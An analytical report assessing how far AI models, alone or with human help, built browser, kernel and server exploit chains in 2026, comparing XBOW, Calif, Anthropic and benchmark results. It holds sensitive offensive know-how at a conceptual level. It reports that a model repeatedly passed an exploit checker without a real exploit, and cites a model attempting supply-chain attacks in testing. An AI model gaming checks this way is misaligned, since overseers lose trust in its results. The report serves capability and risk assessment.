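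The project also differed from a real attack in its timing. Calif reported bugs as it found them, and Google fixed one of the graphics bugs in March and the V8 bugs, in the source code, on 14 and 15 April. The exploit first ran from beginning to end in early May, on a version without the fixes. By the time it was reliable, it would probably have failed on a fully updated browser. A team working for a spyware vendor would not have reported the bugs, so it would have had longer to use them.

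### XBOW's six days

XBOW's researchers got past the last barrier with a chain they built from 2 to 7 August 2026. The three bugs, described earlier, were all zero-days, and the user only had to load a page. Google paid $250,000, the most its Chrome programme offers for one report.

The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Dolan-Gavitt says XBOW ran several campaigns in parallel instead of asking any single agent for a complete exploit. One campaign searched broadly for vulnerabilities, while others worked on corrupting memory in V8, escaping V8's sandbox and escaping the renderer's sandbox. Another joined the stages together.

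Running the campaigns side by side saved time because nobody had to finish the V8 exploit before starting on the escape. It also produced spare exploits, which improve the odds in the same way as a second try at each stage. If each of three stages has a 70 percent chance of working, one independent spare for each raises the chain's chance from 34 to 75 percent.

XBOW soon needed one of the spares because one version of the chain relied on a bug that Google already knew about, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). Antipov (2026), in *ИИ XBOW самостоятельно собрал цепочку взлома Chrome и Windows*, adds that this made the version ineligible for the reward. Because every stage had a defined interface, XBOW could swap in another part and keep the rest. An attacker wouldn't have needed to replace the bug, since a known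 bug still works until users have the fix. The bugs in the final chain would also have been usable for a while. Google released fixes for two of them on 25 August and 3 September, 18 and 27 days after XBOW finished.

#### What the researchers decided

The agents searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas, wrote proofs of concept and developed the stages of the chain. According to Dolan-Gavitt, people chose the targets, gave the agents context, questioned their results, redirected searches that were going badly and decided which parts to join. The chain therefore belongs on the assisted route, but near the middle of the scale because the agents wrote so much of the exploit.

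Some publicity for the award made the work sound more autonomous than it was. The headline of Antipov's Russian article says that XBOW's AI assembled the chain by itself, but the text says that a person chose the directions and made the decisions, and that the result doesn't prove AI could have done it alone. XBOW's press release, published in Chinese by 蕃新聞 as *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), calls the award the first of its kind for an automated hacking platform. In it, chief executive Oege de Moor credits the result to one researcher, using about $40,000 of computing over six days.

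It isn't entirely clear that only one person was involved. The Hacker News also reports that Dolan-Gavitt built the awarded chain alone with the agents, but in his own account he refers to "researchers" making the decisions. Perhaps he did nearly all of the hands-on work and colleagues advised him. Whether those colleagues spent an hour or a week on it matters a good deal for measuring uplift.

XBOW reconstructed the $40,000 figure from its usage logs, using OpenAI's standard rates. It is 25 times what Pedhapati's July run cost. For the extra money, XBOW got unpatched bugs, an escape from the renderer and the backup routes. At the $200 an hour that Pedhapati charged for his own time, $40,000 would buy about five weeks of one expert's work, which is very little by the standards of earlier Chrome chains.

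GPT-5.6 Sol was a public model, but it rarely helps ordinary users with exploits. XBOW probably had looser restrictions, so other subscribers might not have been able to do the same.

### How much faster was it?

Dolan-Gavitt reports that XBOW's first chain took two months and the one that won the award took six days. XBOW's baseline is six to nine months for four people. Taken at face value, that makes the first chain 3 to 4.5 times faster in calendar time and the award-winning chain 30 to 45 times faster. If one person really built the award-winning chain alone, the baseline would have required 120 to 180 times as much labour.

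The six days came after a lot of preparation. XBOW set itself the challenge at a staff meeting in Malta in January, The Hacker News reports, and by August it had already built one chain. How large the speed-up looks depends on how much of that earlier work counts:

| Period | Time | Speed-up over 6–9 months per chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Awarded chain only | 6 days | 30–45 times |
| First chain only | 2 months | 3–4.5 times |
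| Average of the two chains | about 33 days each | 5.5–8 times |
| January to 7 August, for both chains | 6–7 months | roughly 2–3 times |

The last row makes AI look worse than it should, because XBOW was presumably not working on Chrome the whole time. The first row overstates AI's effect, because a team that has just built a chain knows the code, has its tools ready and may have ideas left over, so its next chain would be quicker even without AI. Project Zero's move from the Pixel 9 to the Pixel 10 was similarly quick.

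Two months is the better estimate for a group attempting its first chain. Six days is closer to what an experienced group, such as a professional exploit vendor, can do once everything is in place. The time fell for at least two reasons, practice and better models, and two data points are not enough to separate their effects. Antipov mentions that XBOW used earlier models as well as GPT-5.6 Sol.

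The baseline is also uncertain, because it is a recollection by a company that sells AI hacking tools. Calif's similar estimate of six months to a year gives it some support, although Calif also had a fast result to advertise. But four people working for six to nine months comes to about 100 to 160 person-weeks, while Project Zero's timings for its two-bug Pixel 9 chain add up to only about 18. The Pixel chain was a different and luckier job, but with 18 person-weeks as the baseline, one person working for six days would be some 15 to 20 times faster, which is a large gain but far less than 120 times.

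### A Mac, but not yet a phone

Full exploit chains for phones are a large part of the claim, and public accounts of building them with AI are much harder to find. An expert team may have published one for iPhone or Android, but the closest clear case is on a Mac and covers only one stage of a chain.

In May, Calif announced a kernel exploit for Macs with Apple's M5 chip. These Macs have Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), a set of defences in the chip and the operating system that blocks many ways of corrupting memory. Calif says its exploit is the first public one of its kind to work despite MIE.

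Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit Circumventing M5 Memory* (2026) quotes Calif's timeline. Bruce Dang found the bugs by accident on 25 April. Dion Blazakis joined the company two days later, Josh Maine built the tools, and they had a working exploit by 1 May, within six days of the discovery. Anthropic's Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and assisted throughout the work.

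The exploit needed two vulnerabilities. *Calif MIE, Part I*, a later write-up about exploiting the same flaws, places both in macOS's code for connecting to file servers. One makes the kernel treat an object as the wrong type, and the other leaks memory. *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* quotes Calif as saying that the attack starts from an ordinary user account on the Mac and ends with full administrator powers. This isn't a full chain under the test, because the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine and can't start from a web page or a message.

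It does matter for phones, because recent iPhones also have MIE and an attacker often needs a kernel exploit to complete an attack on a phone. A faster way to build this stage would most interest a spyware vendor that already had a way into the iPhone's browser and out of its sandbox. The vendor would still have to make the exploit work on iOS, where each app has far less access to the kernel than a Mac program does.

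Calif's three-person team is strong, and in its account Calif says only that Mythos Preview helped with each phase, so the six days of work can't be divided between the team and the model. Calif reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple between March and July, according to its *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, so the Mac exploit was part of a steady run of results. Apple fixed the two bugs in macOS 26.6.

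### Who did what

People chose the target in every project, but the division of work after that varied. Pedhapati picked the bugs in April but let Sol Ultra look for them in July. Luong and his colleagues narrowed down lists that the models had written. At XBOW, the agents did the searching and the researchers redirected them when a search looked hopeless.

Calif thinks people are still better at choosing what a model should look at and at following a line of reasoning through many layers of a system. It gives the models the repetitive work, such as tracing a value through nearby functions, naming the parts of a program whose source code is missing, and adjusting an exploit until it stops failing. This matches its own project fairly well, apart from the lemma. But in July Sol Ultra followed a long line of reasoning through V8 with few nudges, so people may not stay better at that.

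How results are checked also seems to be changing quickly. In April, a person had to catch Opus opening Calculator the wrong way. In July, Pedhapati saw far fewer guesses, because the model usually read the code and ran a test before relying on an assumption. XBOW's researchers still questioned their agents' reports, and Calif's researchers tested the models' claims about how reliable the exploits were. Professionals would check anyway before giving an exploit to a customer, so their checking doesn't prove that the models needed it.

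Team size may be the most telling change. XBOW's estimate for the old way assumes four people. The awarded chain apparently needed one, and Calif used three who also had other work. In April, Hacktron's Pedhapati wrote that one person could already supervise several exploit projects at once and that small, capable teams would benefit most. An established vendor could build more chains with the same staff, as the claim predicts, but a company with one or two good researchers can now also do work that used to need a specialist team. None of the three companies is known mainly for selling browser or phone exploits. Companies that specialize in selling them seldom publish, so it is quite possible that some of them built exploits with AI earlier.

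These are the four Chrome projects side by side:

| | Hacktron, April | Pedhapati, July | Calif, March–June | Dolan-Gavitt (XBOW), August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Chrome 138 code inside Discord | Chrome 149 | Chrome 146 on Windows | Chrome Beta on Windows |
| Bugs | Two, already public | Three, already patched | Five, found during the project | Three zero-days |
| Furthest point | Discord's unsandboxed main window | Renderer | Graphics process | Outside Chrome's sandboxes |
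| Time | About a week | Three days | Three months, part-time | Six days, after months of preparation |
| AI cost | $2,283 | $1,597 | No figure | About $40,000 |
| People | One, for about 20 hours | One, "limited nudges" | Three | Apparently one |
| Main human work | Picking bugs, ending dead-end sessions | Setting the stages, occasional nudges | Choosing what the models saw, one key hint | Choosing targets, redirecting agents, deciding what to join |
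| Main AI work | Writing both exploit stages | Choosing bugs, writing and joining the exploit | Suggesting bugs, arranging memory, the lemma | Finding bugs, writing the stages |
| Full chain? | No, it lacks a way into Discord | No | No, one sandbox remains | Yes |

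## Chains that AI built with little human help

Nearly all the public information about AI developing exploits autonomously comes from Anthropic. Between March and October 2026, its Frontier Red Team, which studies what attackers could do with the company's models, published several accounts of exploits that Claude models wrote with little or no help. The exploits came steadily closer to full chains, but the accounts became vaguer about who did what. The team described the model's reasoning almost step by step in March but covered the human role in only a few words in October.

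### March: two exploits and no sandbox

Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and Anthropic reported them to Mozilla, the browser's maker. Anthropic then asked the model to exploit the bugs. Opus succeeded twice in several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000 in total.

*Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) examines how Opus built one of the two exploits. The target was a cut-down version of Firefox's JavaScript engine, running without the rest of the browser. The exploit had to read a secret file and copy its contents elsewhere, which a script in that engine should never be able to do. A program checked the result, and the team had to make its checks stricter several times because Opus kept finding ways to pass without a real exploit.

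The team gave Opus varying hints about which code to look at over roughly 350 attempts. Opus was also lucky with the bug, which made the engine mistake one type of data for another and supplied two useful primitives almost at once. It then got stuck for a while on a circular plan that required the ability to write to memory in order to gain that ability. It got past this by using the same type confusion on a different kind of object. The published transcript shows no human suggesting the idea.

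Anthropic called the March exploits "crude" because they worked only after testers had removed the sandbox and other protections. Ben Asher and colleagues say that Claude was not yet writing full chains. Five other Claude models failed the test.

### April: who joined the pieces?

A month later, Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox test with Mythos Preview. The model produced working exploits in 181 attempts and nearly succeeded in 29 more. The 181 figure counts successful attempts, not distinct bugs, and the target was again the engine alone. Success at this first stage of a browser chain had gone from rare to routine, but the test did not cover the later stages.

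The team also had Mythos Preview attack complete systems with their defences on. It found and exploited vulnerabilities in every major browser. One of its exploits used four vulnerabilities and escaped both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. This appears to be a full chain built by a model, and it was published on 7 April 2026, months before XBOW's.

The difficulty is working out what the staff contributed. Carlini and colleagues mention browser exploits of this kind in three places, and the descriptions don't quite match:

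- In the opening summary, they write that Mythos Preview "wrote" the four-bug exploit. They call two other exploits in the same paragraph autonomous, but not this one.
- In the part on browsers, they explain that the model found its read and write primitives "fully autonomously" in several browsers and combined them into a first-stage exploit. The staff then "worked with Mythos Preview to increase its severity". In one case this produced an attack that let one website read data from another, such as a bank's. In another, "we chained this exploit" with a sandbox escape and a kernel exploit, so that a web page could write directly to the kernel.
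- Later, they list a browser exploit that continues into a sandbox escape among the things the model wrote autonomously.

These may be different exploits or the same one. If reading and writing memory took one bug each, adding a sandbox escape and a kernel exploit makes four, the number in the summary. If they are the same exploit, the model built the first stage by itself and people helped join it to the rest. "Autonomously" in the last passage could refer to writing the pieces, or to a shorter exploit that stopped after escaping the browser's sandbox.

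The web-page-to-kernel chain therefore counts as human-assisted, though nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much help the model got. "Worked with" could mean one message asking the model to add a sandbox escape, or a week of technical discussion, and the staff had the experience for either.

Outsiders also couldn't check the chain in April, because vendors had not yet fixed the bugs. Instead, Carlini and colleagues published hashes of two browser exploits. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash, but anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches. A match would show that Anthropic had that exploit in April, but not who wrote it.

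#### Where "fully autonomous" has a clear meaning

The team did define the term for the FreeBSD exploit mentioned earlier, to mean that no human took part in finding or exploiting the bug after the first request. People contributed by designing the procedure beforehand. Mythos Preview first ranked a project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then searched the files, starting with the most promising, and another copy filtered the results. The team used the same procedure on every project, so it gave the model no technical ideas specific to FreeBSD.

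Mythos Preview could also chain bugs by itself, at least within one layer. The team reports nearly a dozen cases in which it combined two, three or four vulnerabilities to get from an ordinary Linux account to root, which has full control of the machine. In a separate trial, the team gave it 100 known Linux kernel bugs. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them, with no human help after the first prompt.

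None of these Linux exploits is a full chain, because the attacker must already have an account on the machine. But they make it harder to argue that Mythos Preview couldn't join exploits. The staff may have stepped in on the browser chain because the model couldn't do the joining, or because they were curious and didn't want to wait.

In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could combine primitives into complete attack chains, and that this ability had worried the company most. They credited the model with combining the primitives and didn't mention the staff's part. They described no new browser chain, so their statement adds little to the April evidence.

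#### What Mozilla saw

Mozilla provides the best outside check on the spring results, although it checked bugs rather than chains. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, and the sample it has published includes several sandbox escapes.

Mozilla's engineers did a lot of work to get these results. They built their own search system, watched its first runs live and adjusted the instructions, then pointed it at particular files. In the search for sandbox escapes, the model was allowed to simulate a compromised renderer, as Chromium allows its bug hunters to do, so each escape still needed a first exploit to compromise the renderer. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits, so it treated these bugs as dangerous without testing whether they could be exploited.

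Some defences held. Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with the templates its privileged process uses to build objects, so Mozilla locked those templates. In the logs, the model tried this route many times and failed.

### Starting from a patch

To exploit a zero-day, an attacker must first search for an unknown bug, and the search can fail. With an n-day, the fix reveals where the bug is, which is the hardest thing to work out early on. The attacker compares the software before and after the fix to see which lines changed, then works backwards from there.

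A patch also lets a program check a model's attempted exploit by running it on both versions and accepting it only if it works on the old one and fails on the patched one. Heelan considers this kind of quick, reliable check essential for automated search. For a human team, patches mostly save time. Project Zero did about two fifths of its work on the Pixel 9 chain before it had found the two bugs, and patches would have made much of that work unnecessary. But patches don't shorten exploit development itself, and they reveal only the bugs the vendor happened to fix, some of which may be useless to an attacker.

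In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how far Claude models could get toward an exploit from patches alone. Their first test covered 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. The model received the code change, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It did not have the original bug report, any test that would trigger the bug, or internet access.

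Mythos Preview crashed the old version with 14 of the 18 bugs, getting the first crash in about 12 minutes. It turned eight of those bugs into exploits that ran code of its choice, finishing the first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two such exploits.

The second test used 21 bugs in the Windows kernel and was harder, because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. The researchers supplied the old and new programs, an approximate reconstruction of the old source, a list of changed functions and Microsoft's public advisory. They also provided a live Windows machine set up to crash as soon as an attempt corrupted memory. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the bugs. It exploited eight of them, each time going from a restricted user account to SYSTEM, which has full control of the machine. Those eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000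 each.

Xiao and colleagues call these eight "full exploit chains" because each combines several primitives to get past the kernel's mitigations. Like the Linux exploits, they fail the test used here because the attacker already has code running on the computer.

Opus 4.8 failed on Windows, where the stronger model, Mythos Preview, succeeded. In several attempts, Opus 4.8 could read and write kernel memory and had found the kernel's location. Those are most of the pieces an exploit needs, but it never put them together. An expert working with it might well have done so, and the case for the assisted route depends on this kind of help. Nobody tested whether an expert could have helped Opus 4.8, and Mythos Preview didn't need the help.

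Joining a browser-engine exploit and a kernel exploit into a full chain would still take work, because a sandboxed browser process can usually reach much less of the kernel than an ordinary user account can. The attacker would need a kernel bug reachable from inside the sandbox, or a separate sandbox escape first. The Firefox exploits would also have to work in the real browser, which the researchers didn't attempt.

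The researchers conclude that one person with a few thousand dollars and no special expertise can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. This is probably true of someone who has the researchers' tools and a model without safeguards. But the researchers had already prepared the test machines, the comparison of the unpatched and patched versions, and the checker, all of which a novice would have to build or obtain.

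### October: five chains, two of them arguably full

On 27 October, Anthropic published its most advanced results so far in *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026). The results came from an unreleased research model and cover five attacks, on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. Anthropic says it did the work over "the past few months".

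The Chrome attack is clearly a full chain. It started when someone opened a web page on a Mac with an ordinary copy of Chrome, and within seconds it had opened Calculator. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) sets out the four flaws in order:

1. A bug in V8 let the page corrupt the engine's memory.
2. A second bug escaped V8's inner sandbox and gave the attacker control of the renderer.
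3. A timing bug in CacheStorage, a feature that lets websites store files, let the renderer read memory belonging to the main browser process.
4. A bug in FedCM, Chrome's sign-in feature, let the attacker run code in that process, outside the sandbox.

The third flaw revealed the memory layout of the browser process. The attacker needed this before attacking the process because programs place their code and data at unpredictable addresses. The flaw gave no control by itself. XBOW's chain had crossed the last barrier through the crash handler instead.

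Google released the fixes in Chrome 156 on 20 October. By then, according to The Hacker News, Anthropic had reported 62 Chrome flaws that Google went on to fix, all rated high or critical. Thirteen were sandbox escapes, enough for a team to choose the most reliable one and keep the others as spares.

#### The other four

Only one of the other attacks comes close to the test for a full chain:

| Target | What the attack does | Full chain? |
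| --- | --- | --- |
| Safari | A web page reads data from other sites where the user is signed in | No, it doesn't run code outside the sandbox |
| Android | Copies photos and other files from a locked phone over USB | No, the attacker must have the phone in hand |
| Windows | Crashes a server over the network, repeatedly if desired | No, it gives no control |
| Linux | Runs commands as root over the network, with no login | Yes by the three conditions, but on a server |

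These attacks still matter even though they fail the test. The Safari attack, which needs only one visit to a malicious page, could be enough for a spy who wants somebody's email. The Android attack is the closest to a phone chain in Anthropic's reports. *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026) identifies the phone as a Pixel 9. The attack would be useful to a thief or a police force, but not to a spyware operator in another country.

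The Linux attack works on servers that accept multipath TCP, which lets one connection use several network links at once. It gives a remote attacker full control without anyone having to click on anything. The Hacker News lists only one vulnerability for it, so it may not be a chain of several exploits. It also crosses no browser or app sandbox. It still shows striking progress. In April, Mythos Preview had failed to exploit any of the remotely triggerable Linux bugs it found, and about six months later a newer model gained root access over the network.

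#### "Little human involvement"

Anthropic says the five attacks needed only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement". The Hacker News points out that the company doesn't say what a person did at each step, so readers can't judge how much of any chain the model built alone.

"Little" presumably means more than none, because in April the same team used a stricter phrase, "fully autonomously", which it defined as no human involvement after the first request. Little help could include a few messages telling the model to continue, or someone deciding which of 13 sandbox escapes to use, a choice that might take a minute but matter a great deal. XBOW's researchers made that sort of decision themselves in August.

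Google's release notes credit some of the Chrome fixes to "Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, assisted by Claude". Taken literally, this describes a person using AI rather than AI working alone, but the wording may only reflect vendors' habit of crediting people. Ge is also listed as a contributor to the April work, so at least one person had months of practice directing these models before the October results came out.

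The fixes are better evidence about the bugs. Google and Apple both credit Anthropic and Claude with finding specific bugs, so there is little doubt that the model helped find real flaws in Chrome and Safari. The public record for the Windows flaw doesn't list who found it, and there is no public record of the Android fix.

### Which route came first?

The table puts Anthropic's results beside the two assisted projects that got furthest into Chrome. All dates are in 2026.

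| Work and target | Built | Published | Type of bug | Boundary crossed | Human role | Outside confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ben Asher and colleagues, Firefox engine | By 6 March | 6 March | Zero-day when found | None, no sandbox present | Hints across about 350 attempts | Mozilla fixed the bug |
| Carlini and colleagues, unnamed browser | By 7 April | 7 April | Zero-days | All, from web page to kernel | Staff "worked with" the model to extend the exploit | None at publication, only hashes |
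| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox engine | By 8 June | 8 June | N-days | None, engine tested alone | Supplied patches and test set-up | Bugs only |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows kernel | By 8 June | 8 June | N-days | Restricted user to SYSTEM | Supplied patches and test set-up | Bugs only |
| Calif, Chrome on Windows | March to June | Later in the year | Zero-days when found | Renderer to graphics process | Chose what the models saw, gave one key hint | Google paid $117,000 |
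| Dolan-Gavitt, Chrome on Windows | 2 to 7 August | 13 October | Zero-days | All of Chrome's sandboxes | Chose targets, redirected agents, picked the parts | Google paid $250,000 |
| Anthropic, Chrome on Mac | Before 20 October | 27 October | Zero-days | All of Chrome's sandboxes | "Little human involvement" | Google fixed the bugs and credits Claude on some |
| Anthropic, Linux server | Before 15 October | 27 October | Zero-day | Network to root | "Little human involvement" | A public record of the fix |

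If only chains with outside confirmation count, and "little human involvement" is enough for the autonomous route, the assisted route came first by publication date. Dolan-Gavitt described the XBOW chain on 13 October, and Anthropic followed two weeks later, on 27 October. That gap is too small to show anything useful about capability, because researchers usually hold back the details until vendors have shipped fixes.

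The build dates would be a better guide, but only XBOW's are precise, so the order in which the two chains were built is unknown. Google took between two and four weeks to ship fixes for two of XBOW's bugs. If it handled Anthropic's last report at the same speed, that report arrived in late September or at the start of October, and Anthropic's chain is probably the newer one. But Apple fixed the Safari flaw on 29 June, so Anthropic was already finding bugs of this kind before XBOW began its six days of work. Anthropic might have finished the Chrome chain weeks before reporting it, while it reported dozens of other bugs. XBOW had also built an earlier chain, but it hasn't given the dates.

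If the April chain is counted, it comes first on both dates, about four months before XBOW's award-winning chain and more than six months before Anthropic's Chrome report. It also appears to be an assisted chain, judging by the passage about working with the model. But the people assisting were Anthropic's own researchers, with a model that almost nobody else could use. The claim is about established browser and phone exploit teams, so a first chain from Anthropic's staff only partly supports it. If the four-bug exploit was a separate one that Mythos Preview finished alone, the same blog post reported both an assisted chain and an unassisted one, and neither route came first.

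Under a stricter definition of autonomy, in which no human does anything after the first instruction, none of these browser chains clearly qualifies, and there is no phone chain to consider. AI working alone would then have no confirmed success yet. If server exploits that use a single bug also count, it arguably succeeded by 7 April with FreeBSD, where the human role is unusually clear.

Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the messages its staff sent to the model while it built the Chrome chain. The messages would show whether a person chose the chain's parts, and publishing them would help attackers little because Google has fixed the four flaws.

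## What tests of AI working alone leave out

It is hard to tell how much people contributed to most of the exploit chains built in 2026. Benchmarks, which are standardised tests, avoid this problem because a program gives the model a known bug and marks the result without anyone stepping in. The scores are good evidence about AI working alone but weaker evidence about developers using AI, because the tests leave out much of what an exploit team does.

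### How a test runs

For each of ExploitBench's 41 V8 bugs, Lee and Brumley prepared a container with V8's source code from just before the fix, compiled copies of the engine with and without the bug, and standard debugging tools. The model also receives a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it. It works in turns, each consisting of some thinking and an action, such as running a command. A run ends after 300 turns, and each model gets three runs per bug.

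The model can submit programs to an automatic checker any number of times. The checker tests for 16 capabilities in five tiers: reaching the faulty code, triggering the bug, building primitives inside V8's sandbox, building primitives that work outside it, and taking control of the program. To test a primitive for reading memory, it hides a random number and checks whether the exploit can read it back. The exploit must succeed in all three rounds of this test.

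ExploitGym covers more kinds of software than ExploitBench. Of its 898 tasks, 185 are in V8, 193 are in the Linux kernel, and the rest are in ordinary C and C++ programs. The model also starts further along, because it receives an input that already triggers the bug. In the standard set-up described by Cheng and colleagues, it then has two hours to write an exploit that runs unauthorized code and fetches a secret string. A second AI model judges whether the exploit used the intended bug, and partial progress earns no credit.

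Scores have risen quickly on both tests. In May, Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 of ExploitBench's 16 capabilities and GPT-5.5 averaged 4.30, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 73.5 percent, the security company Penligent reports. GPT-6 Astra then got a perfect score, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Models have more room to improve on ExploitGym, since even GPT-6 Cyber solved just under half of OpenAI's slightly smaller version.

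OpenAI runs each model five times on every ExploitBench bug and gives credit for any capability that appears in at least one run, so the reported percentages can be higher than the model's success rate in a single run. Suppose a model fully exploits each bug in 60 percent of its runs, and the runs are independent. Its chance of at least one success in five runs on a given bug is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99 percent. Its chance of doing this for all 41 bugs, and so scoring 100 percent, is about 66 percent.

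The exploits run in a small program that contains V8 but not the rest of Chrome, so even a perfect score doesn't show that an exploit can get beyond the renderer. Lee and Brumley also leave out later work such as evading security software, staying on the device, and coping with a browser version the attacker can't identify in advance.

### What the set-up removes

In both benchmarks, someone has already chosen the bug, which was among the most important human contributions to Tsai's and Calif's exploits.

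Models can make some of these choices, though, including which bug to pursue. The AI security company Irregular chose a product that runs code in a sandbox and told GPT-5.6 Sol to run something outside the sandbox. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol looked through the public source code and noticed a bug fix that the developers had added 55 minutes before the test began. Sol suspected that the installed version still had the flaw, started there, and eventually developed an exploit chain.

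The tests also leave out private knowledge. ExploitBench even instructs the model to ignore any prior knowledge of a bug and work only from what its tools return.

A strong model may not need private knowledge as much as a team would expect. Cheng and colleagues report that when Mythos Preview took the path Lee had once rejected, its exploit worked almost every time, while the known public exploits for the same bug worked only some of the time. That reliability is valuable because a buyer may get only one attempt at a target. The Decoder reports that the model also reproduced another bug that, according to Lee, human researchers had failed to crack for more than a year.

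When one stage of a chain fails, a team can look for a different bug, as XBOW did. ExploitBench supplies only one bug per task, and ExploitGym counts a switch to another bug as a failure. ExploitGym's rule makes sense for measuring whether a model can exploit a particular bug, but it excluded almost a third of Mythos Preview's break-ins from the model's score, even though an attacker could use any of them.

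The benchmarks also don't test whether a model can combine work from several runs. Each run starts from scratch, so a model can't build on a half-finished exploit from an earlier one. Even within a run, a model can earn credit on ExploitBench for reading memory with one program and writing memory with another, without combining the two. Only the highest capability, running code of the attacker's choice, requires a complete exploit.

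### Are nudges a substitute for expertise?

The Decoder reports that "occasional human hints" raised Mythos Preview's average on ExploitBench from 9.55 to 9.90 capabilities out of 16, and GPT-5.5's from 4.30 to 5.51. This seems to show that human help adds very little. If experts could add only 0.35 to the best model's score, they would have little advantage over AI working alone.

But those hints were the automatic coaching messages described earlier, not advice from a human. *Real exploitation is a ladder*, Lee and Brumley's results page for the project, describes the tool that sends them as working "with no human in the loop". The tool sends a message after 50 turns without a submission and whenever the model stops early. At three quarters of the budget, it also sends an instruction to concentrate on the highest capability still within reach.

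None of these messages contains a technical idea. Even the runs without nudges included encouragement, because the standard instructions tell the model not to give up.

The averages come from the project's leaderboard, while the paper counts how many bugs reached each tier. Together they give a mixed picture:

| | Without nudges | With nudges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, average out of 16 | 9.55 | 9.90 |
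| Mythos Preview, bugs taken past V8's sandbox | 21 | 27 |
| Mythos Preview, bugs taken to code execution | 18 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, average out of 16 | 4.30 | 5.51 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, bugs reaching the top tier | 1 | 2 |

With nudges, Mythos Preview got past the sandbox on six more bugs but completed two fewer exploits. The message about concentrating on what is within reach may have led it to settle for less than a full exploit, though with three runs per bug, a difference of two could be chance. Cheng and colleagues report code execution on 21 bugs across both sets of runs combined, but The Decoder wrongly attributes all 21 to the nudged runs.

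Encouragement can help weaker models with longer budgets much more. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with up to 2,000 turns on each ExploitBench task. Without encouragement, both models gave up before using all their turns in more than nine runs out of ten. In a second setup, a program told the models to continue each time they stopped, and the models summarised their own work whenever the conversation got too long. DeepSeek's average rose from 3.07 to 4.90 capabilities and MiMo's from 3.02 to 5.39.

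This partly weakens a conclusion Lee and Brumley drew in May. They saw weaker models stall with plenty of turns left, and inferred that those models lacked the reasoning ability and that a bigger budget would not get them much further. Kang and colleagues tested different models, but found that theirs had often just stopped too soon.

The extra gains soon faded. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600, when it was trying to stop on 42 percent of its turns. Its summaries contributed to the decline. In 83 percent of its runs, DeepSeek wrote in at least one summary that some capability was impossible, then carried that judgement into its next attempt. Some of these judgements were wrong, as DeepSeek later achieved about 11 percent of the capabilities it had ruled out, and MiMo about 14 percent.

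An expert could be very useful at this point, because someone who knows V8 can often tell a real dead end from a false one. Kang and colleagues automated a crude version of that help. When a model tries to stop too often, their program restarts it from a fresh summary. The program also has the model record "X is impossible" as something it hasn't managed yet, whether or not X is possible. They scored this method on the 21 bugs that Mythos Preview had fully exploited. MiMo reached 67 percent of the capabilities, compared with 53 percent when the program only told it to continue and 32 percent when it could stop at any time.

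Much of what Pedhapati did in April was similar, such as ending sessions that were going in circles and starting new ones. The benchmark results suggest that software can take over much of this work. They provide no evidence about hints like the four words that got Calif's project moving again, because no nudge included such a hint.

### A High rating, then a full chain

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran before releasing a model. One of the main findings was that Sol could not carry out end-to-end attacks on hardened targets by itself. Less than a month later, XBOW's researchers used Sol to build their Chrome chain.

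Both can be true under OpenAI's definitions. A model is rated High if it removes obstacles that now limit the scale of cyberattacks. It can do this by automating whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or by automating the work of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that are useful in real attacks.

A model is rated Critical if it can find zero-days of every severity in many important, well-defended systems and write working exploits for them, all "without human intervention". It also qualifies if someone can give it just a broad goal and it then plans and carries out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

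Only OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on autonomy. High requires automation, but an expert can stay in charge while the model automates most of the work. XBOW's exploit chain couldn't have shown that Sol was Critical, because people chose the targets and redirected the agents. The chain also covered only one browser, and Critical requires many systems. A model could therefore help every experienced team build a chain each week and still be rated High.

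#### What Sol lacked

OpenAI used an internal test called VulnLMP to check whether Sol was Critical. Sol spent days at a time looking for vulnerabilities in widely used, hardened software, including browsers. It had to find promising parts of the code on its own and discard misleading crashes, which the two benchmarks didn't require.

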